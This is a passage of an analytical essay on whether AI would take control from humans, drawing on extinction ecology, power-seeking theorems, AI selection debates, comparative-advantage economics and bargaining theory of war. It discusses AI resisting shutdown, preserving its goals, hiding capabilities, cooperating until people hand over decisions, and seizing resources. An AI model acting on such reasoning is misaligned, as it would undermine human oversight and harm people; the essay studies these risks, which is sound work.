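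The size of these debts varies widely. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* examined 147 remnants of European grassland where farming changes had reduced the habitat. The number of long-lived specialist plants matched the older landscape better than the current one, which suggests that some were already headed for local extinction. Short-lived specialist butterflies showed no such lag over about 40 years. *Extinction debts and colonization credits of non-forest plants in the European Alps* found a debt in 66% of 135 plant species, but only about 10% of the expected local extinctions across all 135 had yet to happen. Debts are therefore common, but they don't mean that most survivors will die out.

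People are long-lived, more like the trees than the butterflies, so a decline could take decades to show. If AI made a profession uneconomic, its members might go on working for thirty years while hardly anyone trained to join them, and the employment figures would look healthy for much of that time. A few decades without visible harm from a better competitor are therefore weak evidence that coexistence will last.

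### What happened to the large animals

Humans are the only case of a species far more intelligent than those around it. Their spread coincided with an extinction unlike any other of the past 66 million years. Large land vertebrates disappeared all over the world and in every climate zone, mostly during the last ice age and since, while very few species of small land animals, plants and sea creatures died out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* lists these as facts that any explanation has to account for. In *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary*, Felisa Smith and colleagues (2018) estimated that the average weight of a North American land mammal fell from about 98 kilograms to about 8, and warned that the largest land mammal left in a few centuries could be the domestic cow.

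Researchers have argued about the cause of the large-animal extinctions for more than 200 years. Most now accept that humans at least contributed, but many also give climate change a role. Some evidence comes from the genomes of surviving species, which hold clues to how many ancestors an animal had at different times. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the histories of 139 living species of large animals and found that 91% had declined, even though the loss of rivals could have allowed their numbers to rise. The largest species declined most steeply. The declines became widespread on all landmasses between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, which fits the spread of humans better than it fits the climate. The study estimates that the total number and weight of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years.

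People reached different islands at different times, which allows a partial check on whether extinctions followed their arrival. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* found that mammal extinctions on Madagascar sped up after people first arrived, between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago. Extinctions also sped up in the Caribbean, although the range of possible dates for the start of that increase begins slightly before the earliest date for human arrival. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* found that many bird extinctions since 1500 came within a century of colonisation by technologically advanced people.

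As in the gorilla problem, people could cause an extinction without planning it or even noticing it. Large mammals breed slowly, so a band of hunters who killed slightly more animals each year than were born could wipe out a herd over many generations without anyone seeing it shrink.

### The reach of human hunting

*The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (Darimont, Fox and colleagues, 2015) compiled 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that predators kill in a year. Modern hunters and fishers killed adult prey at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators. The highest figure is for fish, according to Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015). On land, hunters killed plant-eaters such as deer at about the same rate as wild predators did, but killed large carnivores at nine times the wild predators' rate. Carnivores are the animals most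 likely to compete with people for meat or attack their herds. *Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators* attributes drastic declines among them to overhunting, habitat loss and conflict with people.

Sustainable Fisheries UW's *The unique ecology of human predators* objects that the 14-fold figure compares humans with other predator species one at a time. If ten kinds of fish each eat 3% of the herring and a fleet takes 20%, the fleet looks nearly seven times as deadly as a typical predator, even though the fish together eat 30%. The objection weakens the claim that people are the main cause of death for their prey, but doesn't affect the count of how many kinds of animal people take.

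Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, used Red List data on 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people kill or capture 14,663 of them, almost a third. They also compared humans with 19 other predators, each within its own range, and found that humans used about 5 to 300 times as many species. People exploit every species that jaguars eat. People eat only about 55% of the species they exploit, and on land they take more species as pets than as food. For 39% of the exploited species, human use is classed as a threat on the Red List.

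Darimont and Cooke's team attributes this reach to advanced cognition, cooperation in hunting and the technology that followed, such as nets that easily catch fish when they group together for defense. But a comparison in the same paper suggests that individual intelligence is less important. A separate study of about 800,000 kills by subsistence hunters around the world found only 504 prey species, about 3% as many as humanity as a whole exploits. Subsistence hunters are as intelligent as anyone else, but they lack factory ships, freezers and buyers on other continents.

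How people hunt also affects how many species they endanger. *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers* drew on the food web of the Sanak islands in the North Pacific and added a human-like predator to about 100 simulated webs averaging 41 species each. About 4 species died out when the predator fed lightly on everything and switched prey as species became scarce, compared with about 8 when it fed heavily on half of what it could eat. Real communities have sometimes shown similar restraint. Darimont and Cooke's team cites Indigenous fisheries that took Pacific herring sustainably for millennia, before industrial fishing made the stocks collapse. These fisheries show that a far more intelligent predator can leave its prey in good shape, although the fishers depended on the herring coming back.

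### Rats, crows and bacteria

Many species have benefited from human expansion. Crows feed on roadkill and rubbish. According to *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, more than 80% of the world's archipelagos probably have invasive rodents, and most of those rodents arrived on ships. Bacteria are hardly affected by which species is dominant. In *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that bacteria outweigh humanity more than a thousand times.

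Rats are a counterexample to the gorilla because they have survived centuries of human attempts to get rid of them. Conservationists can clear an island of rats with enough poison and time, but nobody has a plausible plan for clearing a continent. Human supremacy is therefore nearly complete over large animals that breed slowly and need space, but weak over small ones that breed fast and eat almost anything. Even so, rats have no control over where people build cities or how much rubbish they throw away. People are much more like gorillas than rats in body and breeding habits, but unlike either animal, they can anticipate a competitor and debate how to respond.

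### Does a bigger brain help?

If intelligence decided which species win, brainier animals should do better across the animal kingdom. Biologists usually test this with relative brain size, the size of an animal's brain for its body, which is a crude measure of intelligence but is available for hundreds of species. Daniel Sol and colleagues (2008), in *Brain size predicts the success of mammals introduced into novel environments*, found that mammals with relatively large brains were more likely to establish themselves where people released them. This is probably because a flexible animal can work out what to eat in a place where its ancestors never lived.

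Larger brains seem to have helped mammals survive humans as well. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* reports that the mammals that died out during the human expansion had smaller brains for their size than those that survived. The paper notes that animals with no experience of people may have succumbed even to light hunting. Learning quickly that humans were dangerous would have been a large advantage.

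The advantage of a larger brain disappears against today's threats. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016) analysed 474 species and found that brain size had no direct effect on extinction risk but raised it indirectly. Mammals with bigger brains have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have fewer at a time, so their populations recover slowly from losses. Great apes are among the most intelligent animals, and every species except humans is endangered.

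Together, these studies suggest that intelligence helps an animal cope with new conditions but slows its reproduction, and which matters more depends on the threat. But a developer can copy trained software in minutes, however capable it is, so the slow reproduction of clever mammals is no reason to expect clever machines to be held back.

The studies also provide little evidence about dominance. They measure whether a species gets established or dies out, and an animal can establish itself and survive without controlling other species. Wiping out other species also doesn't seem to require greater intelligence. The rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail that people released on Pacific islands to control another snail, probably wiped out more than a hundred native snail species, and nobody has attributed this to its intelligence.

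### Livestock and captive ants

Domestication is the closest parallel to enslavement in nature. Farmers decide where a cow lives, what she eats, which bull she breeds with and when she dies. Domestication has also made cattle one of the most numerous large mammals ever. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that livestock make up about 60% of the weight of all mammals, people 36% and wild mammals 4%. *The global biomass of wild mammals*, a 2023 revision by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, put livestock at about 630 million tonnes, people at 390 million and wild mammals at 60 million, with two thirds of that last figure in the sea.

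Cattle are safe from extinction because people control them, so they would count as winners if survival were the only measure. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, had no such protection, and the last one died in Poland in 1627.

Humans keep large numbers of working animals only while the animals are useful. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around the time of the First World War, and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Farmers stopped breeding the animals because they no longer needed them, not out of hostility. If AI forced humans to serve it, it could likewise let their numbers fall once it no longer needed their work.

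Domestication did take intelligence, at least in its later stages, when breeders chose animals for particular traits, but ants do something similar with very little. Workers of the Amazon ant, *Polyergus*, which biologists have traditionally called a slave-maker, raid the nests of a related group of ants, *Formica*, and carry off the pupae. When the captives emerge as adults, they learn the colony's smell and treat the colony as their own. They gather food, nurse their captors' young and feed the captors, which can't feed themselves. A *Polyergus* worker isn't noticeably cleverer than the ants she steals, but she has better jaws for fighting.

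Slave-making ants don't need to guard their captives, because a captured *Formica* worker doesn't know she is in the wrong nest. Human slaveholders have to watch people who know they are captives and want to leave. The ants' method isn't foolproof, since in one North American group the captives kill many of their captors' young. But it shows that one species can put another to work without outwitting it, by exploiting an instinct the other already has. If machines ever did control people's labour, doing it this way would be easier than using force, since people already work hard for money and approval without asking where either comes from.

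The raiders also depend on their captives. *Polyergus* can't afford to exterminate *Formica*, because it needs fresh raids to replace workers that die.

### One planet and one clever species

Human history shows that a more intelligent species can gain lasting control over most large animals, mostly without intending to.

It is much harder to say how likely intelligence is to lead to dominance again. Evolution has produced only one species with human-level intelligence on one planet, so there is no second case to compare. The single case is also biased, because only a species that had become both intelligent and powerful could write books about whether the two go together. If intelligent animals had evolved several times and usually died out without becoming powerful, the survivors would still find their own history just as convincing as evidence that intelligence leads to power.

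Besides intelligence, humans have hands, language, fire and a habit of learning from one another over generations, and many researchers give this collective learning most of the credit for human dominance. The timing partly supports them. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but the general decline of large animals began no more than 76,000 years ago, and factory fishing is barely a century old. Human brains did not grow to match this increase in impact, so something else must have changed.

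Neanderthals may be a better comparison than gorillas. They lived in the same places as early modern humans, hunted many of the same animals and had brains about as large. They disappeared within several thousand years of our ancestors' arrival in Europe, though some of their genes survive in people today. Climate, disease and small numbers may all have contributed. If competition was the main cause, even a slight advantage was enough, and it need not have been in intelligence.

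## Whether a goal-seeking machine would have reason to take control

LeCun argues that machines would have no motive to dominate because they never went through natural selection. Even if he is right about evolution, taking control might still be a sensible step towards some ordinary goal. People often do things they have no urge to do, as when they renew a passport because they want to travel.

### From almost any goal to the same means

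The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. As Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains, it rests on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. In outline:

1. A machine has a final goal and chooses whatever actions serve it best.
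2. Some means, such as staying switched on, help with almost any final goal.
3. The machine will therefore pursue those means, whatever its final goal is.
4. People can switch the machine off, change its goal or keep resources from it, so pursuing those means can bring it into conflict with them.

Bostrom listed five such means: survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Keeping the same goals is the least obvious. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal to making as few as possible, because the world would then end up with fewer paperclips.

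Bostrom also held that intelligence doesn't favour any final goal over another, which he called the orthogonality thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Bostrom thought that even this machine would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and eliminate possible threats. Humans might be threats, and their bodies also contain material the machine could use. He concluded that existential catastrophe looked like the "default outcome" of building a superintelligent machine.

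### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically. Critics had said that the fear came from projecting human instincts onto machines, so the paper uses a model that contains no instincts.

The model is a Markov decision process, a simplified picture of making decisions over time. At each step, the world is in one of a fixed set of states and the agent takes an action. The state and action together determine how likely each possible next state is. A reward function assigns each state a number. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present.

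Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The formula has no term for control over people. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

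A simple example is a robot that must choose between two actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other leads to a junction where it can settle for good in any of three end states, A, B or C. The robot cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up. We don't know its reward function, so we draw the rewards for shutdown, A, B and C independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to be the highest, so there is a 75% chance that the best end state is A, B or C. If the junction led to 99 end states instead of three, the chance would be 99%. The robot doesn't need to fear shutdown to avoid it, because one of the other end states usually has a higher reward.

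The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and an open state gets it in the other eighteen. Turner and colleagues proved a general version by counting such reassignments. Most of them favour the action that leads to more end states, or at least no majority favours the other action. Since shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even if those functions are unrelated to the game's score.

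Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can observe fully. Trained systems rarely behave optimally and seldom see everything relevant. They also conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet understand formally when this would disempower anyone. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement of optimality and found the same tendency in a wide range of retargetable decision procedures, meaning that changing a setting, such as the goal, redirects them towards different outcomes. The argument therefore can't be dismissed just because real machines don't behave optimally, but a better objection is that nobody picks a machine's goals by shuffling rewards.

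### What the count leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that discussions of Bostrom's argument often treat as one. The first is that certain means would help most agents reach their goals. A stronger claim is that most intelligent agents would pursue those means. The strongest is that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and the fear of takeover depends on this claim. Thorstad says that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

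He argues that the theorem doesn't support the strongest claim. At most, it suggests that a machine already set on disempowering people would resist shutdown. In Turner's mathematical sense, an agent with more power is better placed to reach its goals, which might include saving the whales. Seeking power in this sense therefore doesn't imply seeking power over people, but the objection doesn't rule out the tendency to avoid shutdown.

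Thorstad's next objection concerns that tendency. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can move among but never leave. For the robot, suppose Dreamland contains 97 end states, each a different way of counting sheep. The best of the 100 end states is now in Dreamland 97 times out of 100, so the same reasoning predicts that most machines will go off and count sheep. If a defender of the theorem accepts this, the danger is easy to fix. If the defender replies that a clever machine would see all 97 states as much the same, then the number of states doesn't reliably predict the machine's behaviour, and it can't support the prediction about shutdown either.

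Dreamland is a strong objection to arguments that count states, but a weaker one to Russell's coffee robot. That robot's goal lies outside Dreamland, and nothing that happens there will bring anyone a coffee. We know the robot's goal, so we can predict, without counting states, that it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Instrumental convergence therefore still holds for particular goals, but the claim that it holds for "most" goals loses much of its support.

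Thorstad's last objection is that developers train a system towards some goals and away from others, so counting the possible goals that favour taking control doesn't show how likely the system is to seek it. He compares this with his own values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder were added as options, most ways of ranking the four would put a crime first, but he would still be no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't rank them at random.

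Suppose the robot's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its designers add half a point to the reward for shutdown. The probability that shutdown is best rises from 25% to about 73%. But a robot that values shutdown most will switch itself off immediately. The designers want one that works until someone turns it off and then doesn't resist, which takes finer control over its goals than a bonus provides.

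This objection removes the premise that a machine could just as easily have ended up with any rearrangement of its goals. The theorem is still a reason to worry if training leaves goals largely arbitrary. Turner himself now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward as a trained system's goal, because reward shapes how the system behaves during training but need not become what it pursues.

Training can go wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he points out that many such examples come from very simple systems, and that none involves an error nearly large enough to cause a catastrophe. Misalignment can also be minor, as in a machine that slightly overvalues green tea. Using one of Russell's examples, he also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to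 cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a machine with quite different goals might give the same answer. Tests of what models do when their goals conflict with their instructions are more informative.

### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Gallow accepts more of Bostrom's argument than Thorstad does. He assumes that a superintelligent machine, which he calls Sia, has randomly selected desires, and asks what Sia would rationally do. He mainly objects to inferring that something is rational to pursue because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, if Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building advanced technology first would delay the delivery.

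Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the robot's case. Random desires are as likely to favour shutdown as end state A, and they are more likely to favour the open branch than shutdown only because that branch also leads to B and C. A commenter on a draft of the paper similarly argued that most of the best plans could start with the same step even if, for any two plans, each is equally likely to be the better one.

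Gallow finds that Sia would be biased towards acts that give her more choices later, leave less to chance, and preserve her desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, although keeping choices open may sometimes involve these. The biases can also conflict. In the discussion of the draft, Gallow said that an act that opens up more choices tends to leave more to chance, and that he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. His result on preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

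So Gallow removes step 3 in the outline, the inference that a machine will pursue whatever would help it. That leaves a mild preference for keeping options open, which he thinks is at best weak support for Bostrom's "default outcome". But his examples work partly because the pursuit has large drawbacks. If a passer-by reached for the milk robot's off switch, stepping aside would take the robot a second and let it finish the errand. Gallow warns against assuming that drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises, since a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and we don't know what Sia wants. That is fair for many drawbacks, but a more capable machine is less likely to fail, which makes a risky pursuit more attractive for a wide range of goals.

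### When power becomes predictable

Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one option lets an agent do everything another option does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

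Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and then "more power" may have no clear meaning. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has to choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should choose the first ability, because it would then be certain to be happy, whereas the second would give it a probability of 11/12. An agent that wants only one of the ten should choose the second, which gives it a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't say which ability it will prefer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can avoid this problem.

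He rejects the premise that we can always predict an agent's behaviour from its power without knowing its goals, but he makes an important exception for absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it liked, so having it would serve almost every goal, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. If a machine has a good chance of gaining such power, instrumental convergence becomes a useful prediction, unless the machine already expects to do very well without it or trying has very serious downsides. The prediction is much less useful in a world with many strong parties, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

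A machine's motive to take control depends partly on its capability. A machine with little chance of overpowering people may have no reason to try, but it could acquire one as its chances improve, even if its goals stay the same. Good conduct by a weak system is therefore limited evidence of how a strong one would behave.

Developers might train a machine to avoid seeking power even when power would help it reach its goals. Tarsney considers such an aversion and notes that if we knew nothing about a machine's preferences, an attraction to power would be just as likely. Developers do know something about a machine's preferences, because they train it. Tarsney is unsure whether removing unwanted tendencies will be hard, but he adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

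### When goals clash

Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. He expects one agent's gain in power to come at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way.

A forum reply to LeCun argues that any two agents with different goals are playing what it calls the "Game of Dominance". The game has no rules, and whoever gets closest to its goal wins. A goal here is only a way of ranking possible states of the world, so a player doesn't need to want to rule. A bird that fakes a broken wing to lead a fox away from its chicks beats the fox without wanting power over it. The reply says LeCun wrongly assumes that people and AI will never come into conflict. It agrees with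 him that winning takes more than intelligence, but argues that AI has other advantages, such as speed, memory and the ability to copy itself. AI's easiest way to win might be to cooperate until people had willingly handed over enough decisions.

The reply refutes the claim that a machine would need an evolved drive to seek control. It is less convincing as a prediction, because different goals often don't conflict. A stamp collector and a marathon runner can both succeed without getting in each other's way. Conflict arises only when one party's success hinders the other's, so the ecologists' question of how far two competitors need the same things applies here too. Even then, a machine might gain more by trading with people than by seizing what they have.

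### Wild evolution or breeding

In all these arguments, a machine's reason to take control comes from calculation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* that machines could also acquire something closer to an animal's drive. Natural selection can work without genes, as long as individuals vary, traits pass from one generation to the next, and those traits affect survival. AI systems meet these conditions because they vary between companies, new versions build on older ones, and the market discards the weaker ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to make people hand over more decisions to the most effective AI agents. He thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

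The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered him in a journal article. Boudry (2025) summarizes their case in *The Selfish Machine*. He accepts that AI meets the three conditions, but notes that dogs do too, and breeders have made most dogs friendly. He attributes selfishness to blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Biologists call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. By that test, AI was still domesticated in early 2025. People decided which systems to develop and release, and companies hurried to correct chatbots that behaved badly.

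Boudry doesn't think competition has to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Even a hostile government would have no use for a weapon that attacked its makers.

The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks, because deception is harder to detect than a plane crash. Boudry quotes a passage that points to the same problem, in which Darwin wrote that people can select only for "external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on the whole machinery of life. A developer who keeps the systems that seem honest may end up with systems that are only good at seeming honest. Breeders also sometimes select for aggression. Boudry mentions pit bulls and Rottweilers, which people bred to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their owners, and an army might want much the same from a machine.

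The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Boudry agrees that superintelligent systems could evolve a drive to dominate if people ever let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment. His example is Robotic Park, which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined as a walled factory where robots fight for control and the winners copy themselves. Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AI, but still worries about other routes to disaster. They still disagree about whether competition will move AI from conditions like dog breeding to conditions like those in Robotic Park.

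Hendrycks's view would gain support if customers kept using deceptive systems after discovering the deception, because those systems did the job better, and if companies that restrained their systems fell behind competitors. It would gain more support if AI systems began choosing which successors to train, or kept running copies of themselves that nobody could withdraw. Boudry and Friederich's view would gain support if developers found such traits and withdrew the systems that had them, even when they lost sales by doing so, and the traits then became rarer in later generations. The decline would have to appear in tests that the developers had never used in training. A decline only in familiar tests would fit both views, because selecting systems that only appear to behave well would have the same result.

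## Whether a stronger party gains more by trade than by seizure

A machine may want things that people have, such as land, electricity or their work. It could seize them or buy them, but buying destroys nothing and leaves the seller able to trade again. In ecology, a weaker competitor can survive because the two species need different things. Economists make a similar argument based on differences in what two parties do well, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even with a partner that can make everything with less labour.

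### Why the worse worker still gets work

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or do 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or do two repairs. The AI is better at both jobs, which economists call an absolute advantage. But to do one repair, the AI gives up two reports it could have written in the same time, while the person gives up only half a report. Because the person gives up less, they have a comparative advantage in repairs and should do them.

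The AI would need 2.4 minutes to do two repairs, and in that time it could write four reports. A person who does the repairs instead gives up one report. Both are better off if the AI pays the person between one and four reports for the two repairs. If the AI became ten times faster at both jobs, the repairs would take it about 14 seconds, but it could still write four reports in that time, so the same payments would benefit both. Both sides can gain from trade however large the gap in ability, unless the stronger party is better at everything by exactly the same proportion.

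People may no longer be able to earn a living wage. Suppose anyone can buy as many hours of AI work as they like at a price of c per hour. An AI does fifty repairs in an hour, so each repair costs c/50, and nobody has a reason to pay a person more than that. A person who does two repairs an hour therefore earns c/25, which is $20 an hour when c is $500 but only $0.40 when c is $10. At the lower price, a person who switched to reports would earn even less, $0.10 an hour.

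Reports and repairs get cheaper as the wage falls, so an hour's pay always buys four reports. But people also need food and housing, which depend on land and energy. Someone who needs $3 an hour to live would fall short once c dropped below $75. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory identifies who should do which task to maximise output, but that the wage at which everyone finds work may not give people as much as they want or need.

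This wage also affects how much the stronger side would lose by ending the trade. A customer who pays a person $0.40 for two repairs could get them from the AI for the same price, so all the gain from the trade goes to the person, and the customer would lose nothing if the person disappeared. Trade restrains the stronger party only if that party profits from it, and cheap AI labour reduces the profit.

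### Scarce computing power

Much of the dispute among economists is about what happens to c. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) argues that people might always have plentiful, well-paid jobs, however good AI gets, provided that something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. This could be a shortage of computing power, or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. If the AI in the example became ten times faster but its hours stayed scarce, customers would bid up the price of each hour. If that raised c tenfold, to $5,000, the person would still earn $20. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that people stay in work because they are short of time, while AI is short of computing power.

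Whether an AI system gains more by trade or by seizure depends heavily on which resource is scarce. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine a system that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task. If it is short of chips, each chip-hour it spends steering a maintenance robot is an hour not spent finding primes. It would do better to hire people to look after the servers in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as vaccine formulas. But if it is short of energy, people are a burden because they need energy too, an example of what ecologists call niche overlap. The system would then have an incentive to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable system might build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage, so more capability could make the conflict less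 likely.

Some economic models give less reason for hope about wages. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises one by Pascual Restrepo, in which AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and labour's share of the economy approaches zero. Wages need not be low for this to happen, since a steady $20 an hour is a shrinking share of any economy that keeps growing. The paper then drops Restrepo's assumption that all kinds of task cost the same to automate. If handling physical objects takes far more computing power than is available, people can keep that work for a long time, and indefinitely if computing power stops growing.

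In other models, some work might stay human for a different reason. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay for any task with easily measured results will fall towards the cost of computing. Work that is hard to measure keeps a premium only until someone finds a way to measure it. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every domain if they coordinate others well enough. But in the case the paper plots, productive people who coordinate poorly lose their jobs as AI improves, and wages fall even for the coordinators. In each of these models, human pay holds up only where AI remains expensive or needs human help.

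### Horses after the engine

Horses are the usual counterexample to Smith. When engines arrived, horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something, but the number of horses in America fell because a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and stabling it. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

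The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people aren't like horses, because machines are less perfect substitutes for people than they were for horses, and because people own wealth. In the discussion under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a commenter replies that imperfect substitution may not last. If AI could do everything a person does with fewer physical resources, people would have a comparative advantage only in theory. In practice, it would make more sense to use their food and fuel to run more AI.

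Ownership is the stronger part of Tabarrok's answer. Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own shares in the companies that make the machines. A person who owned part of a chip factory could live comfortably even with a wage of $0.40 an hour. But people without property would need someone to share with them, and property protects its owner only while someone can stop others from taking it.

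Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, doubts that anyone could stop a superintelligence from seizing resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he points out that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage did not make it more profitable for Europeans to trade with Native Americans than to take their land. The land could be worth more than the labour of the people living on it. He applies this to the sunlight that reaches Earth, a share of the Sun's output so small that he compares it to $77 from a billionaire's fortune. For a superintelligence to gain more by trading with people than by taking their sunlight, they would have to use it to produce more of what the superintelligence values than it could produce itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the more general argument that nobody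 has to pay people whom they can force to work, or whose resources they can take.

In the worked example, a person who works 2,000 hours a year at $0.40 an hour earns $800. If the land that feeds this person could produce $5,000 worth of solar power, the machine would gain more from the land than from the person's labour. Smith's argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes property rights.

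But the machine could also rent the land, and seizing it would bring losses too. Yudkowsky is writing about a superintelligence that could take what it wanted and lose almost nothing. A system that people could still damage or defeat might lose more in a fight than it would pay in rent.

### A bargain that beats fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why reasonable governments ever go to war. War destroys things, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war eventually produced. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why a government that expected to gain by fighting couldn't have gained even more by bargaining.

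Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100. The stronger side would win a war with a probability of 90%, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 5. The stronger side can then expect 90 − 5 = 85 from war, and the weaker side 10 − 5 = 5. Any split that gives the stronger side between 85 and 95 is better for both than fighting. In general, if p is the stronger side's chance of winning and the costs are c₁ for the stronger side and c₂ for the weaker, its share has to lie between

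p − c₁ and p + c₂

As long as fighting uses up some resources, there are settlements that both sides would prefer to war. Superior strength alone therefore gives an AI system a reason to demand a great deal, but not to attack. If 100 units of resources were at stake, the AI system had a 99% chance of winning, and a war used up only 0.5 units from each side, people might have to settle for between 0.5 and 1.5 units, which might not be enough to live on.

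Fearon finds two convincing reasons why bargaining can still fail. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and it may gain by bluffing. An AI system might hide what it can do, or a government might exaggerate how easily it could shut the system down, and either bluff could lead the other side to reject a deal it should have accepted. The other is that one side may have an incentive to break the deal later. Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but he thinks side payments can usually settle those.

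### When power is shifting

Broken promises are the greater danger when one side is growing stronger. Suppose an AI system would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year, and each side would lose 5 by fighting in either year. By fighting now, people can expect 70 − 5 = 65 and the AI 30 − 5 = 25. A permanent split of 70 to 30 in people's favour would be better for both. But next year the AI could expect 85 from fighting, so it would have reason to demand a new split that left people with 15 at most. Knowing this, people might attack while they still had the advantage.

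The AI could offer people more now to avoid a war, but that probably wouldn't be enough. Say that this year accounts for a tenth of everything at stake. If the AI gave up all of it, people would have 10 out of 100, plus at most 15% of the remaining 90, or 23.5. That is far less than the 65 they expect from war. In Fearon's analysis, the problem is that the rising side can't commit to not using its power later; the growth of its power doesn't cause war by itself.

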